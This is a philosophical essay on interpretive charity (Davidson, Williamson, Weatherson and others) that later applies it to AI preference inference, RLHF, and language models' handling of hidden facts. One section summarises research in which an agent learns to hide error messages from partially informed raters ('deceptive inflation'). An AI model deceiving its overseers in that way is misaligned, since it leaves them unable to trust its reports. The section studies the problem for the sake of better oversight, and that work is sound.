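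Williams also needs a demanding notion of rationality. *Structural* rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, for instance that her beliefs are consistent and that she does what she thinks will get her what she wants. *Substantive* rationality also requires that she has good reason for those attitudes. Siantonas describes Williams's argument that structural rationality is not enough. In the example, Lucy is in Leeds and wants to buy a house she has visited in York. (We can set the story a few centuries ago, so that she can't telephone anyone there.) On the standard interpretation, she believes the house is there now. On a paranoid interpretation, she believes nothing exists beyond what she can currently see and affect, although she expects the house to be there when she arrives next Tuesday.

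The paranoid beliefs are consistent, and they explain why Lucy signs the contract, since she wants to sleep in the house on Tuesday night. Only the substantive standard rules out the paranoid interpretation, because she has no good reason to think that York disappears whenever she leaves it.

Knowledge maximization also favours the standard interpretation, at least while the house is standing, because Lucy can know that it is there. If the house burned down an hour ago, her belief that it is there is no longer knowledge, so it no longer counts in favour of that interpretation. The fire makes no difference on Williams's principle, because no news of it has reached Leeds.

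### False belief, true belief or no belief

In ordinary cases, Grandy, Lewis and Williams would agree that whether Mara has a true belief, a false belief or no belief depends first on her evidence and only then on where the parcel is.

| Mara's evidence about the red parcel | Where it is | What she thinks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw it go into the shop | at the depot | it is at the shop | false belief |
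| She saw it go into the shop | at the shop, after a trip to the depot and back | it is at the shop | true belief, but not knowledge |
| She saw it go in, and a neighbour told her that a driver moves half the parcels every night | at the depot | it could be in either place | no belief about which |

Knowledge maximization leaves a tie in all three cases, because Mara doesn't know where the parcel is in any of them. Evidence-relative charity breaks the ties without considering what would have happened if the driver had stayed at home.

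Charity relative to the subject's own evidence also gives better results about the past. Davidson doubted that anyone had ever really believed that the earth was flat, because a person so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that we should ask what evidence people had. Until travellers compared the stars visible from distant places, the idea that the earth was flat was not especially unreasonable, so there is no reason to doubt that people believed it. Aristotle argued against several earlier thinkers who did, and it would be uncharitable to him to suppose that no one held the view he was arguing against.

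An example from Colin McGinn illustrates how much error this version of charity tolerates. A brain in a vat, connected to a speech device, produces the sentence "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode stimulates its visual area. As McGinn presents Davidson's method, the sentence must be about the electrode, and so it is true. McGinn would work out what experiences the brain is having and then assume that it trusts them. On his account, the brain falsely believes that something round and red is in front of it. This is surely the more natural description, at least of a brain like Ruth's that once had eyes. But if a subject can be reasonable and wrong about nearly everything, evidence-relative charity can't provide the general tendency towards truth that Williamson wanted to use against the sceptic.

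### Human mistakes and superhuman reasoning

Beliefs that come naturally to people are not always reasonable. Suppose that one person in 100 has a certain disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 17 per cent chance (100 in 595) of having the disease, though many people would put it at 95 per cent.

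One of Williamson's objections to Grandy concerns a creature that never makes this kind of mistake. Other things equal, the principle of humanity favours an interpretation on which the creature reasons as badly as we do. But people's quirks come from biology and history, and it would be odd if the creature's superior reasoning counted against the correct account of its thoughts.

Grandy's defenders can reply that he was mainly giving advice about translating other people, who do share our quirks. Siantonas confirms that Grandy was mainly interested in how we find out what people mean, and left it fairly open how much this tells us about what makes a translation correct. The principle survives Williamson's objection as advice, but not as a constitutive principle. A defender could ask what we would think in the creature's place if we also had its powers of reasoning. But that replaces a question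 about human nature with one about what a creature with those powers would have reason to believe, which is much closer to Williams's principle.

Williams does not make resemblance to humans the standard, but he admits that our theories of justification were designed for the human case. For example, our ordinary ideas about deduction may depend on beliefs having a language-like structure. To predict how an alien thinks, we would need either an account of its psychology and of what is rational for a creature of its kind, or a theory of rationality that does not depend on such assumptions, and we have neither at present. So although his principle does not penalize a superhuman reasoner, we might not know how to apply it to one.

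Williams has the opposite problem with ordinary patients, because a principle that makes people as rational as possible might credit them with the right answer, 17 per cent. He can reply that the principle covers everything a person is disposed to do. If a patient would pay a great deal for treatment and would give similar wrong answers to similar questions, crediting him with the right answer makes the rest of his behaviour look foolish. This seems a good account of what makes the interpretation correct. But an interpreter who has just met the patient and knows nothing of these dispositions would do better to follow Grandy and expect the usual mistake.

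### Which explanations excuse an error

Williamson raises a different objection to rules that, like Davidson's, excuse errors when the interpreter can explain them. Every error has an explanation. If a man calls a fox a rabbit in broad daylight, a neuroscientist could in principle describe the events in his brain that led him to do so, but this would not make the interpretation more plausible. Anyone who proposes such a rule therefore needs to specify which explanations excuse an error.

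Under evidence-relative charity, an error is excusable if the subject's evidence supported it. Mara's error about the parcel passes this test, but the man's error about the fox does not, unless something is wrong with the light or his eyes. The test is fairly definite, but to apply it we need to know what evidence is and when it supports a belief.

Williams treats facts about which evidence justifies which beliefs as basic, and doesn't try to derive them from physical facts. Siantonas reports that Williams is content to leave the details to epistemologists, who have to work them out anyway. Williamson can object that this leaves the standard vague, but not that it leaves something unreduced, since he doesn't reduce knowledge to anything simpler either. Siantonas agrees to some extent that the standard is vague, and thinks Williamson's approach has a firmer foundation.

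### If evidence is what the subject knows

Williamson holds that a person's evidence is all and only what she knows. If he is right, the rival principles are much closer than they look, because the rule for interpreting Mara becomes to assign her the beliefs that her knowledge supports.

An interpreter could first use knowledge maximization to conclude that Mara knows the parcel went into the shop last night, and then use the rule about support to conclude that Mara therefore thinks it is still there. She doesn't use the news about the driver in either step, because Mara doesn't know it. Mara's false belief that the parcel is still there isn't evidence either, so the interpreter can't use it to justify ascribing further beliefs.

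The two principles are still distinct. A rule that requires beliefs to fit the evidence doesn't require the subject to have much evidence. An interpretation could satisfy it by crediting Mara with knowing only how things look to her, and with a few cautious beliefs that fit this. Williamson's principle counts against that interpretation because it gives Mara so little knowledge. Conversely, his principle doesn't favor an interpretation for attributing a false belief to her, however well her evidence supports that belief. Someone who accepts his account of evidence therefore has a reason to want both principles.

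Siantonas's standard is being best disposed to know, and believing what one's knowledge supports could be part of meeting it. Siantonas compares two ways of finding out about trains, reading the station's timetable boards and listening in on the staff. The boards are the better source in general, even if they are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes right. Similarly, expecting parcels to stay overnight where a courier left them is a good way to acquire knowledge, although it failed Mara this time.

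### When knowledge is not evidence

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, accepts that all evidence is knowledge but denies that all knowledge is evidence. Suppose you study the pigeons within three miles of your house and find that they all eat the same food. You can infer, and so come to know, that the pigeons up to four miles away eat it too. You can't infer the same about those between four and five miles away, because pigeons adapt to local conditions. But if everything you know is evidence, what you inferred about the fourth mile should support the same conclusion about the fifth, and so on around the world.

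The same argument applies to Mara. She saw the parcel at six in the evening, so she can reasonably conclude that it was still there at seven. If this conclusion became evidence as good as seeing the parcel at seven, she could use it to draw a conclusion about eight, and eventually about next month. An interpreter who followed each step would ascribe to her a confidence that nobody would have. Perhaps Williamson could reply that repeated inferences eventually stop producing knowledge, since each one adds to the risk of error. Weatherson's question would then be why the last conclusion she knew to be true did not support one more inference.

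Weatherson's solution is that evidence is *basic* knowledge, which needs no further reason to support it. What Mara saw is basic, unlike what she infers from it. A conclusion can become basic later if she reasonably forgets how she reached it, since people aren't obliged to remember the source of everything they know.

### The Interpretation Game

Sometimes it is unclear whether a fact is part of a person's evidence. In one of Weatherson's examples, Parveen notices her old friend Rahul across a restaurant. She didn't expect to see him there, and the conditions for recognizing people aren't perfect. Her evidence might be that Rahul is in the restaurant, or only that someone who looks like him is.

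Weatherson treats such questions as a game between two players, Human and the Radical Interpreter. Human wants to choose the action with the highest expected value, given the evidence Human actually has. The interpreter decides what that evidence includes, and wants Human's actual choice to be rational. Suppose someone offers Human a bet on a proposition *p*, such as that Rahul is in the restaurant. Human gains 1 if *p* is true and loses 100 if it is false. Given the rest of Human's evidence, the probability of *p* is 0.9.

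If *p* is part of the evidence, it is certain, and the bet is worth 1. If it isn't, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. In this table, Human's payoff comes first and the interpreter's second.

| | *p* is evidence | *p* is not evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human takes the bet | 1, 1 | −9.1, 0 |
| Human declines | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In two outcomes, neither player could do better by changing only their own choice: Human takes the bet and *p* is evidence, or Human declines and *p* is not evidence. Human is rational in both, so requiring rationality doesn't by itself determine what the evidence is.

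To choose between them, Weatherson borrows an argument from the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. In it, two players each choose between a risky option and a safe one. The risky option pays 4 if both choose it, and otherwise nothing. The safe option pays *x* whatever the other player does, but each player sees only an estimate of *x*, which may be off by up to 0.25.

1. A player whose estimate is above 4.25 can be sure that *x* is more than 4, so she plays safe.
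2. A player whose estimate is just below 4.25 must allow about an even chance that the other player's estimate is higher and that he will play safe. The risky option is then worth only about 2 to her, so she plays safe too.
3. Both players can work this out, so the point above which they play safe drops to 3.875. By the same reasoning it drops to about 3.6, and it continues to fall towards 2.

In the end, each player acts as if the other were equally likely to choose either option. Weatherson shows that the argument still works if only one player is uncertain about the payoffs. People don't always know exactly what their evidence is, so the argument applies to Human.

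If Human treats the interpreter's two choices as equally likely, taking the bet is worth (1 − 9.1)/2 = −4.05, and declining is worth 0. Human should decline, and the interpreter, who can predict this, leaves *p* out of the evidence. But if the possible loss is 15 instead of 100, the bet is worth −0.6 without *p* and (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 on average. Human should then take the bet, and the interpreter includes *p* in the evidence. Taking the bet is better than declining whenever the possible loss is less than 19.

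So whether Parveen's evidence includes Rahul's presence depends on what she stands to lose, even though she sees the same thing in each case. Weatherson accepts this, but it makes the interpreter's work harder. To decide what Mara's evidence is, the interpreter may need to know what depends on her being right, as well as what she saw and heard.

The demand for rationality also limits how an interpreter can divide up someone's evidence. In an example by Ram Neta, Kate's life depends on reaching Main Street by noon. At a crossing she sees one sign for Main Street and another for State Street, which doesn't matter to her. Suppose that so much is at stake that she ought to check the first sign against a map. Weatherson argues that her evidence still can't include that she is on State Street while leaving out that she is on Main Street. The signs are equally reliable and she has the same information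 about both, so it would be irrational for her to treat them differently. The interpreter therefore includes in her evidence only what is written on the signs, and Kate doesn't know that she is on either street.

### Charity and the word "know"

These accounts of evidence, like Williamson's principle, rely on the notion of knowledge, and philosophers disagree about what "know" means. *Contextualists* hold that the standard for calling something knowledge varies with the speaker's situation, while *invariantists* hold that it is always the same. Moderate invariantists, including Williamson, think most everyday claims to know are true, whereas sceptical invariantists think most are false.

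Stoutenburg argues in *Principles of Interpretive Charity and the Semantics of Knowledge Attributions* that the outcome of this dispute depends on the kind of charity one assumes. Suppose you say that you know your car is in the north part of the car park. Someone asks whether you are sure you didn't leave it in the south, and you admit you don't know after all. A contextualist can count both statements as true, because the question raised the standard for knowledge. A moderate invariantist who thinks you knew all along must count the second as false, and a sceptic must count the first as false. Since sceptics reject nearly all everyday claims to know, truth maximization ranks contextualism first and scepticism last.

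Stoutenburg opposes this with a principle of *linguistic sensitivity*, which favours interpretations on which people understand their own words. People who say they have a million things to do will admit, if challenged, that the number is smaller. They knew what "a million" meant and were exaggerating. Truth maximization would wrongly favour giving "a million" a looser meaning. People also tend to take back claims to know when someone raises a possibility of error that they can't rule out. According to Stoutenburg, we should expect this if they understand "know" as the sceptic does. If contextualism were true, they should instead reply that the new question has no bearing on what they said before.

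The second principle partly resembles evidence-relative charity, because it concerns whether people's reactions make sense given what they understand. Stoutenburg leans towards it, partly because philosophers who study knowledge by considering examples must assume that they understand the word "know". But the argument from retraction is not conclusive. A person who hears the question about the car park may become less confident. If knowing requires confidence, she knew before and no longer does, so a moderate invariantist can accept both of her statements.

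Williamson's principle of knowledge maximization depends on what knowing requires. If knowing something required ruling out every possibility of error, hardly anyone would know anything about the world. Nearly all interpretations would then attribute no such knowledge to the subject, and the principle could not choose between them. If contextualism is correct, the principle is incomplete until it specifies which standard the interpreter should use to count a subject's knowledge. Williamson can't easily use the principle to settle the meaning of "know" in his favour, because a contextualist can say that, in the car example, you knew first that you met the everyday standard and then that you did not meet the stricter one.

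## An AI that knows more than the people it interprets

Lewis's imagined interpreter knew every physical fact about Karl. No computer system does, but many know more about a town's shops, roads and weather than their users do, and have to infer what those users want from how they behave. Researchers call this task *inverse reinforcement learning*. It starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward they seem to be pursuing, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given and the system finds behaviour that earns it.

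Davidson's friend and her yawl presented a similar problem, with meaning in place of desire. If Mara leaves home without an umbrella, she may not mind getting wet, or she may not expect rain. The system has to infer both her preferences and her beliefs from one action. The usual solution is to assume that people choose roughly the best action open to them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this assumption a big limitation when the person is still learning to act well. They prove that some methods of inferring such a learner's preferences by observation have guarantees, while in other cases no guarantee is possible.

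"Best" here means best given the facts, but a system can only judge the facts from its own information. A design that simply assumes people are competent may therefore attribute that information to them. This has the same effect as maximizing agreement, even if no engineer chose agreement maximization as a theory of belief.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a system can't learn from people's behaviour both how they choose and what they value without further assumptions. The paper doesn't connect this with charity, but the result resembles the lesson of Int and Int\*, that too many interpretations fit the same behaviour.

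### The closed café

Suppose Mara is walking along a street that leads to a café. The assistant on her phone knows that the café is closed today because of a burst pipe. On mornings like this, Mara wants coffee 80 per cent of the time and just wants a walk the other 20 per cent. If she wants coffee, the chance that she will take this street is 5 per cent if she knows about the closure and 90 per cent if she doesn't. If she just wants a walk, the chance is 50 per cent either way.

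To find the probability that she wants coffee, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of each desire by the chance that it would lead her down this street, and compares the results.

| What the assistant assumes | Coffee | Walk | Probability that she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara knows about the closure | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 29% |
| Mara doesn't know | 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 88% |
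| There is a 20% chance that she saw the notice | 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.584 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 85% |

The 0.73 in the last row is a weighted average, 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90. The assistant has the same evidence about Mara's movements in every row, and its arithmetic is always correct. It reaches the wrong conclusion in the first row only because it assumes she knows a fact she hasn't heard.

This mistake does harm in two ways. The assistant decides that Mara probably wants a walk, so it doesn't suggest another café. It also doesn't mention the closure, because it assumes that she already knows, and it would have no reason to tell her even if it were certain that she wanted coffee. An assistant that overestimates what people know will tend to withhold information they need.

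More observations can make an assistant's conclusions less accurate if it is wrong about what a person knows. Suppose Mara's preference is lasting, and next week she walks towards a different café that has also closed without her hearing of it. An assistant that assumes she knew about both closures now puts the probability that she likes coffee at 4 per cent, while one that assumes she knew about neither puts it at 93 per cent.

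The assistant doesn't need to be certain about what Mara knows, because her choice of street is evidence. A coffee drinker who had seen the notice would probably have gone elsewhere. If the chance that she had seen it was 20 per cent before she set out, it falls to 4 per cent once she takes this street. A walk would be the more likely explanation only if the assistant had started out more than 91 per cent sure that she had seen the notice.

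### The versions as design rules

An engineer could turn each version of charity into a rule for the assistant, though Davidson and Williamson weren't designing software. Suppose Mara has not seen the notice. Each candidate interpretation combines a desire with a belief.

| Interpretation of Mara | Chance of taking this street | Belief shared by the assistant | Belief true | Belief is knowledge |
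|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, thinks the café is open | 90% | no | no | no |
| Wants coffee, thinks it is closed | 5% | yes | yes | no |
| Wants a walk, thinks it is open | 50% | no | no | no |
| Wants a walk, thinks it is closed | 50% | yes | yes | no |

Agreement maximization gives extra weight to the second and fourth interpretations, on which she agrees with the assistant, and the fourth fits her behaviour much better. How far this misleads the assistant depends on the size of the extra weight. If the assistant starts from a 20 per cent chance that she knows, multiplying the weight of both interpretations by 10 lowers the probability of coffee from 85 to 70 per cent. Multiplying by 100 lowers it to 40 per cent, and with larger multipliers it approaches the 29 per cent in the first row of the earlier table.

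Truth maximization favours the same two interpretations, because the café is closed. The two rules would differ if the plumber had finished early and the café had reopened. But the assistant would have to go by its own information, like the traveller with the nugget, so it would make the same choices under either rule.

Knowledge maximization gives no credit to any of the four, because Mara was not in a position to know about the pipe, so it does not push the assistant towards the mistake. But to apply the rule, the assistant needs a model of what she could have seen or heard, such as whether she walked past the door last night or opened an email from the café. It also has to decide what to do when she has seen nothing, since the rule then leaves the same tie as with the parcels.

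The tie matters less in this case than in the earlier one. Suppose Mara missed the notice, and the assistant treats her as having no opinion about whether the café is open. Suppose also that a coffee drinker with no opinion would take this street 60 per cent of the time. The probability that she wants coffee is then 80 per cent instead of 85, so the assistant still has good reason to tell her about the closure. But it would be worse at predicting things that depend on her expecting the café to be open, such as whether she has arranged to meet someone there.

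Evidence-relative charity directly uses the model of what Mara could have seen. She has bought coffee there on other weekday mornings and has no evidence that today is different, so she can reasonably expect the café to be open. This justifies the 90 per cent figure for a coffee drinker who missed the notice, and hence the answer of 85 per cent. Grandy's more human standard helps with details such as how often people read emails from cafés.

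Both rules work only as well as their model of what information the person has access to. If an assistant put the chance that Mara had seen the notice at 95 per cent because the notice was public, it would give coffee a probability of only 43 per cent. It would make nearly the same mistake as an agreement maximizer, despite following a better principle.

### Inferring what mistaken people want

An early system of this kind closely resembles the café example. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated people looking for somewhere to eat on a small grid of streets. Each simulated person has preferences among the restaurants and beliefs about which are open, and may be prone to temptation. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), with expected utility calculated using the person's own beliefs.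 The person acts at random if α is zero, and more reliably takes the option that seems best to them as α increases.

The program then works backwards from the observed path. For each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses, it calculates how likely a person with that combination would be to take the path, and uses the result to assign the combination a probability. It can therefore infer what the person believes and wants together, without having to settle the beliefs first.

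In one episode, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The route avoids a tempting doughnut shop, but it also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. Assuming the person firmly believed the noodle shop was open, they would be most likely to take this path if they liked noodles. Otherwise, the path is no evidence of whether they like noodles. The program keeps both explanations and weighs them.

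Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same walk, without telling them what the walker knew. One wrote that the man had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the vegetarian café. The program and the human judges agreed on the three best kinds of explanation, and explanations that cited false beliefs or preferences scored higher than those that cited temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once, along routes that suggested the person was trying to avoid temptation. Of these participants, 54 per cent still judged that the person preferred the vegetarian café. The program put the probability at 59 per cent.

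These results show that the program interprets people much as other people do, but not that its interpretations are correct, since the simulated walkers had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among the priorities for later work. They don't mention the principle of charity, but their program follows Lewis in one important respect. It assumes that people revise their beliefs sensibly in light of new evidence, so the beliefs it ascribes to them depend on their evidence rather than the program's. It constrains their initial beliefs much less, because it starts by treating a wide range of them as equally likely. A model of access would narrow that range.

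### Raters who see only part of what happened

Companies that train language models also infer what people want from how those people judge the models' behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters say which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. A program infers a scoring function from many such choices, and the model learns to behave in ways that score well. The usual method assumes that the raters saw everything that happened.

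Lang and colleagues examined what follows if human raters see only part of what an AI does. In their main example, an AI agent is supposed to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent never attempted it or tried and hid the failure.

An example with invented figures shows how the inference goes wrong. Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −5, no attempt at 0 and a hidden failure at −6. She sees a log that doesn't mention the second installation and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent has hidden a failure, so she values the log at 0.2 × −6 + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2. A program that assumes she saw the failure will infer that she values hidden failures at −1.2, well above visible ones, and the agent will learn to hide its errors. A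 program that uses her actual 20 per cent estimate, and already has the correct value of 0 for no attempt, can solve the equation and recover −6.

To state the general result, Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing an agent's behaviour with the behaviour that would really be best:

- *Deceptive inflation* makes the rater overestimate the agent more on average, and improves how good its behaviour looks to her.
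- *Overjustification* makes the rater underestimate the agent less on average, but at a cost in real value. A student who uses a whole weekly meeting to prove how hard she has worked, and leaves no time to plan the next week, does this.

They prove that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, an agent whose behaviour is best according to the ratings but not in reality must show at least one of these faults compared with truly optimal behaviour.

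Lang and colleagues then tested a method that takes the rater's partial view into account, using a simulated rater in four versions of two installation tasks. The usual method found the best behaviour in none of the four, while the corrected method found it in three. Ambiguous feedback explains the corrected method's one failure. They attribute one of its successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous in that case as well.

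The invented example can be ambiguous too. If the program doesn't know how the rater values no attempt, then values of −4 for no attempt and +10 for a hidden failure would also explain her −1.2, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × −4 = −1.2. Even if the program knew exactly what she believed, it couldn't tell whether she likes or dislikes hidden failures. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs produce only small errors about her values.

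Their model requires the rater to have probabilities for every possible sequence of events, which nobody has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these with beliefs about a few features that matter to the rater. Their example comes from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as though the hand had grasped the ball. If a program knows that a rater believed this, it can treat her approval as approval of grasping.

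Lang and Forré's example about computer code shows when this works. Suppose a rater gives a working program a score of 2 (the scores here are invented) without noticing its security hole. A learner that assumes she noticed will conclude that holes don't bother her. A learner that models her beliefs correctly learns nothing about holes from this score, and Lang and Forré point out that her feedback would then be compatible with a scoring function that rewards holes. Now suppose she notices the hole in a second program, the same in every relevant respect, and gives it −8. The learner that models her beliefs can attribute the difference of 10 to the hole. The learner that assumes she noticed both holes has seen the same features score 2 and −8, and its best compromise is that a hole lowers her score by about 5.

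A rater can be wrong about some of what she sees without preventing a correct inference, as long as her beliefs vary enough. Lang and Forré prove that they vary enough if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed she was seeing.

All of this assumes that someone knows what the rater believes. Lang and Forré relax the assumption by asking only for a model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right answer even if it doesn't describe the rater exactly. They suggest, but have not yet tried, building such models from large AI models, whose internal states may contain enough information to reconstruct human concepts.

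Neither paper mentions the principle of charity, but both describe what the rater believed on her own evidence instead of assuming that she agrees with the system about what happened. This is close to Lewis's common method, except that Lang and Forré allow her beliefs to be unreasonable.

### What language models do with facts that only they were given

A language model used to represent a rater's beliefs would have to keep those beliefs separate from everything else in its input. People also find it hard to set aside what they know when thinking about someone who knows less, a difficulty psychologists call *the curse of knowledge*. Birch and Bloom found that it could distort even adults' answers in a version of the false-belief test.

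In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave the same task to three OpenAI models. GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge. In every condition, it assigned a probability of practically 100 per cent to the answer that fitted the character's belief. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reasoned less well about what the character believed. Yongsatianchot thinks, and Grandy would have agreed, that GPT-5's perfect score has a drawback, because a system without human biases may be worse at predicting people who have them.

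In this task, the model answers a direct question about a short story, and doing that well doesn't guarantee that it will use the same understanding elsewhere. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests this by having models speak as characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and the model's instructions show that its character doesn't know Spanish. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the model has to answer as someone who didn't understand them, even though it did.

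Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang took the share of replies that mention their own scene's hidden fact and subtracted the share that mention the twin's. A score of 100 points would mean that every reply gave away the hidden fact.

Across 11 models whose weights anyone can download, the average score was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. The models had mostly read the instructions correctly. When asked separately what the character could understand, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87 per cent of scenes, but in the scenes they got right, they still leaked the hidden fact at 68 points. The leaks also affected actions. In four of the models, when characters had to choose where to search, changing a fact they couldn't know shifted their choices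 by 49 to 63 points.

Greater ability did not reliably help. In one family of models, the score for foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest version to 83 in one about ten times the size, perhaps because the larger model understood more of the speech. In another family, the score rose with size and then fell in the largest version, but only to 46.

Commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below about 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points for foreign speech, but fell to 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer. So models can learn to respect the boundary, but some do so only when the input has a certain layout. One downloadable model went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the input presented the scene's state, and a combination of changes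 raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21.

Speaking as a fictional character is a different task from interpreting a real person. Zhang suggests that models may have learned to continue a scene from the full set of facts by training on novels, which routinely tell readers what the characters failed to notice. A model might do better when nobody asks it to write a story. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on asking an assistant what Mara knows, since it might answer correctly and then plan as if she knew about the pipe.

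The most reliable remedy was to keep the hidden fact from the model. Zhang replaced each event that a character couldn't perceive with whatever the character could still observe, such as someone appearing to put something away. The average score across four kinds of hidden information fell from 61 points to zero, and the models used facts the characters knew as often as before. Asking the models to filter the events themselves worked less well, because they often removed information the character should have had. One model's summary reported only that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese.

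Zhang does not discuss knowledge maximization, but it explains why both kinds of failure are errors. A character who repeats what she couldn't hear has a true belief that isn't knowledge, while one who has lost what she did hear has less knowledge than she should. An assistant could follow the same procedure in the café case. It would first describe the morning as Mara has experienced it, without the burst pipe, and use that description to work out what she wants. It would then take the closure into account when deciding what to tell her.

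This requires knowing what she has experienced, and if the assistant doesn't know, it can ask. *Emergence* (2025) describes a simulated system in which a leader that can see the whole scene directs a follower with a narrower view. The leader tends to give directions as though the follower could see what it sees. In the proposed design, the follower checks each instruction against what is in front of it and asks for clarification. Asking Mara would serve the same purpose, and would be more reliable than guessing from the street she is walking along.

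### When the AI is the subject

Some philosophers have also applied Williamson's principle to interpreting AI systems. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024; first published 2021) argues that externalist theories of meaning can explain how humans and AI systems might share concepts. It explicitly adopts knowledge maximization, but holds that the correct interpretation of an AI system is the one that maximizes the interpreter's knowledge rather than the system's.

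The change has practical appeal, since people usually want to learn something from a system's output, and it avoids the question of whether a machine can know anything. But it brings back an old problem. Suppose a system that monitors the pumps at a waterworks has printed the code "F3" 100 times. Each time, a pump was vibrating above a certain limit, and in 90 cases the cause was a worn bearing. Only one of the two operators has a gauge that shows the vibration.

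| If "F3" means | True | Could be the system's knowledge | New to the operator with a gauge | New to the operator without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the vibration is above the limit | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| a bearing is worn | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Williamson's original principle favours the first meaning, before any allowance for naturalness, much as it favoured the cautious meaning of "red" for Mara's ball. The revised principle gives a different answer for each operator, because one with the gauge learns more if "F3" is about bearings, while one without it learns more if "F3" is about vibration. The system is the same in both cases, so the revised principle faces the same difficulty that agreement maximization had with the traveller and the geologist. A defender could count the knowledge of everyone who uses the system, but then the meaning of "F3" would change if the waterworks bought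 more gauges.

Language models also make the counting problems worse. A language model will accept or reject any number of sentences about a person, so a user could quickly change the totals by asking more questions. Al-Khalfa also took a speaker's knowledge as given, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss how researchers try to find out what such a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a model's internal states count as beliefs if they are mostly true, fit together, occur across different subjects and guide what the model does. The first condition looks like a version of truth maximization, and the second resembles Davidson's requirement of coherence.

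To look for such states, researchers often use a *probe*, a small program trained to sort true sentences from false ones using only the activity inside the model. If it succeeds, they infer that the model represents truth. Friedman and Duede doubt that this is enough. Some early probes stopped working when the sentences contained negations. Even a successful probe can't easily distinguish believing something from merely *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. What people accept varies with what is at stake, whereas their beliefs respond to evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers would therefore have to vary both the stakes and the evidence, and observe the model's behaviour in many situations.

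They also point out that a probe might have found something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts, rather than truth itself. This is the difference between agreement and truth again, now in an experiment. The researchers label the training sentences as true or false according to their own beliefs, so a state that tracks what well-informed people think could pass the test as well as one that tracks the facts. The two states would differ only on questions where the experts are wrong, and the researchers don't know which questions those are.
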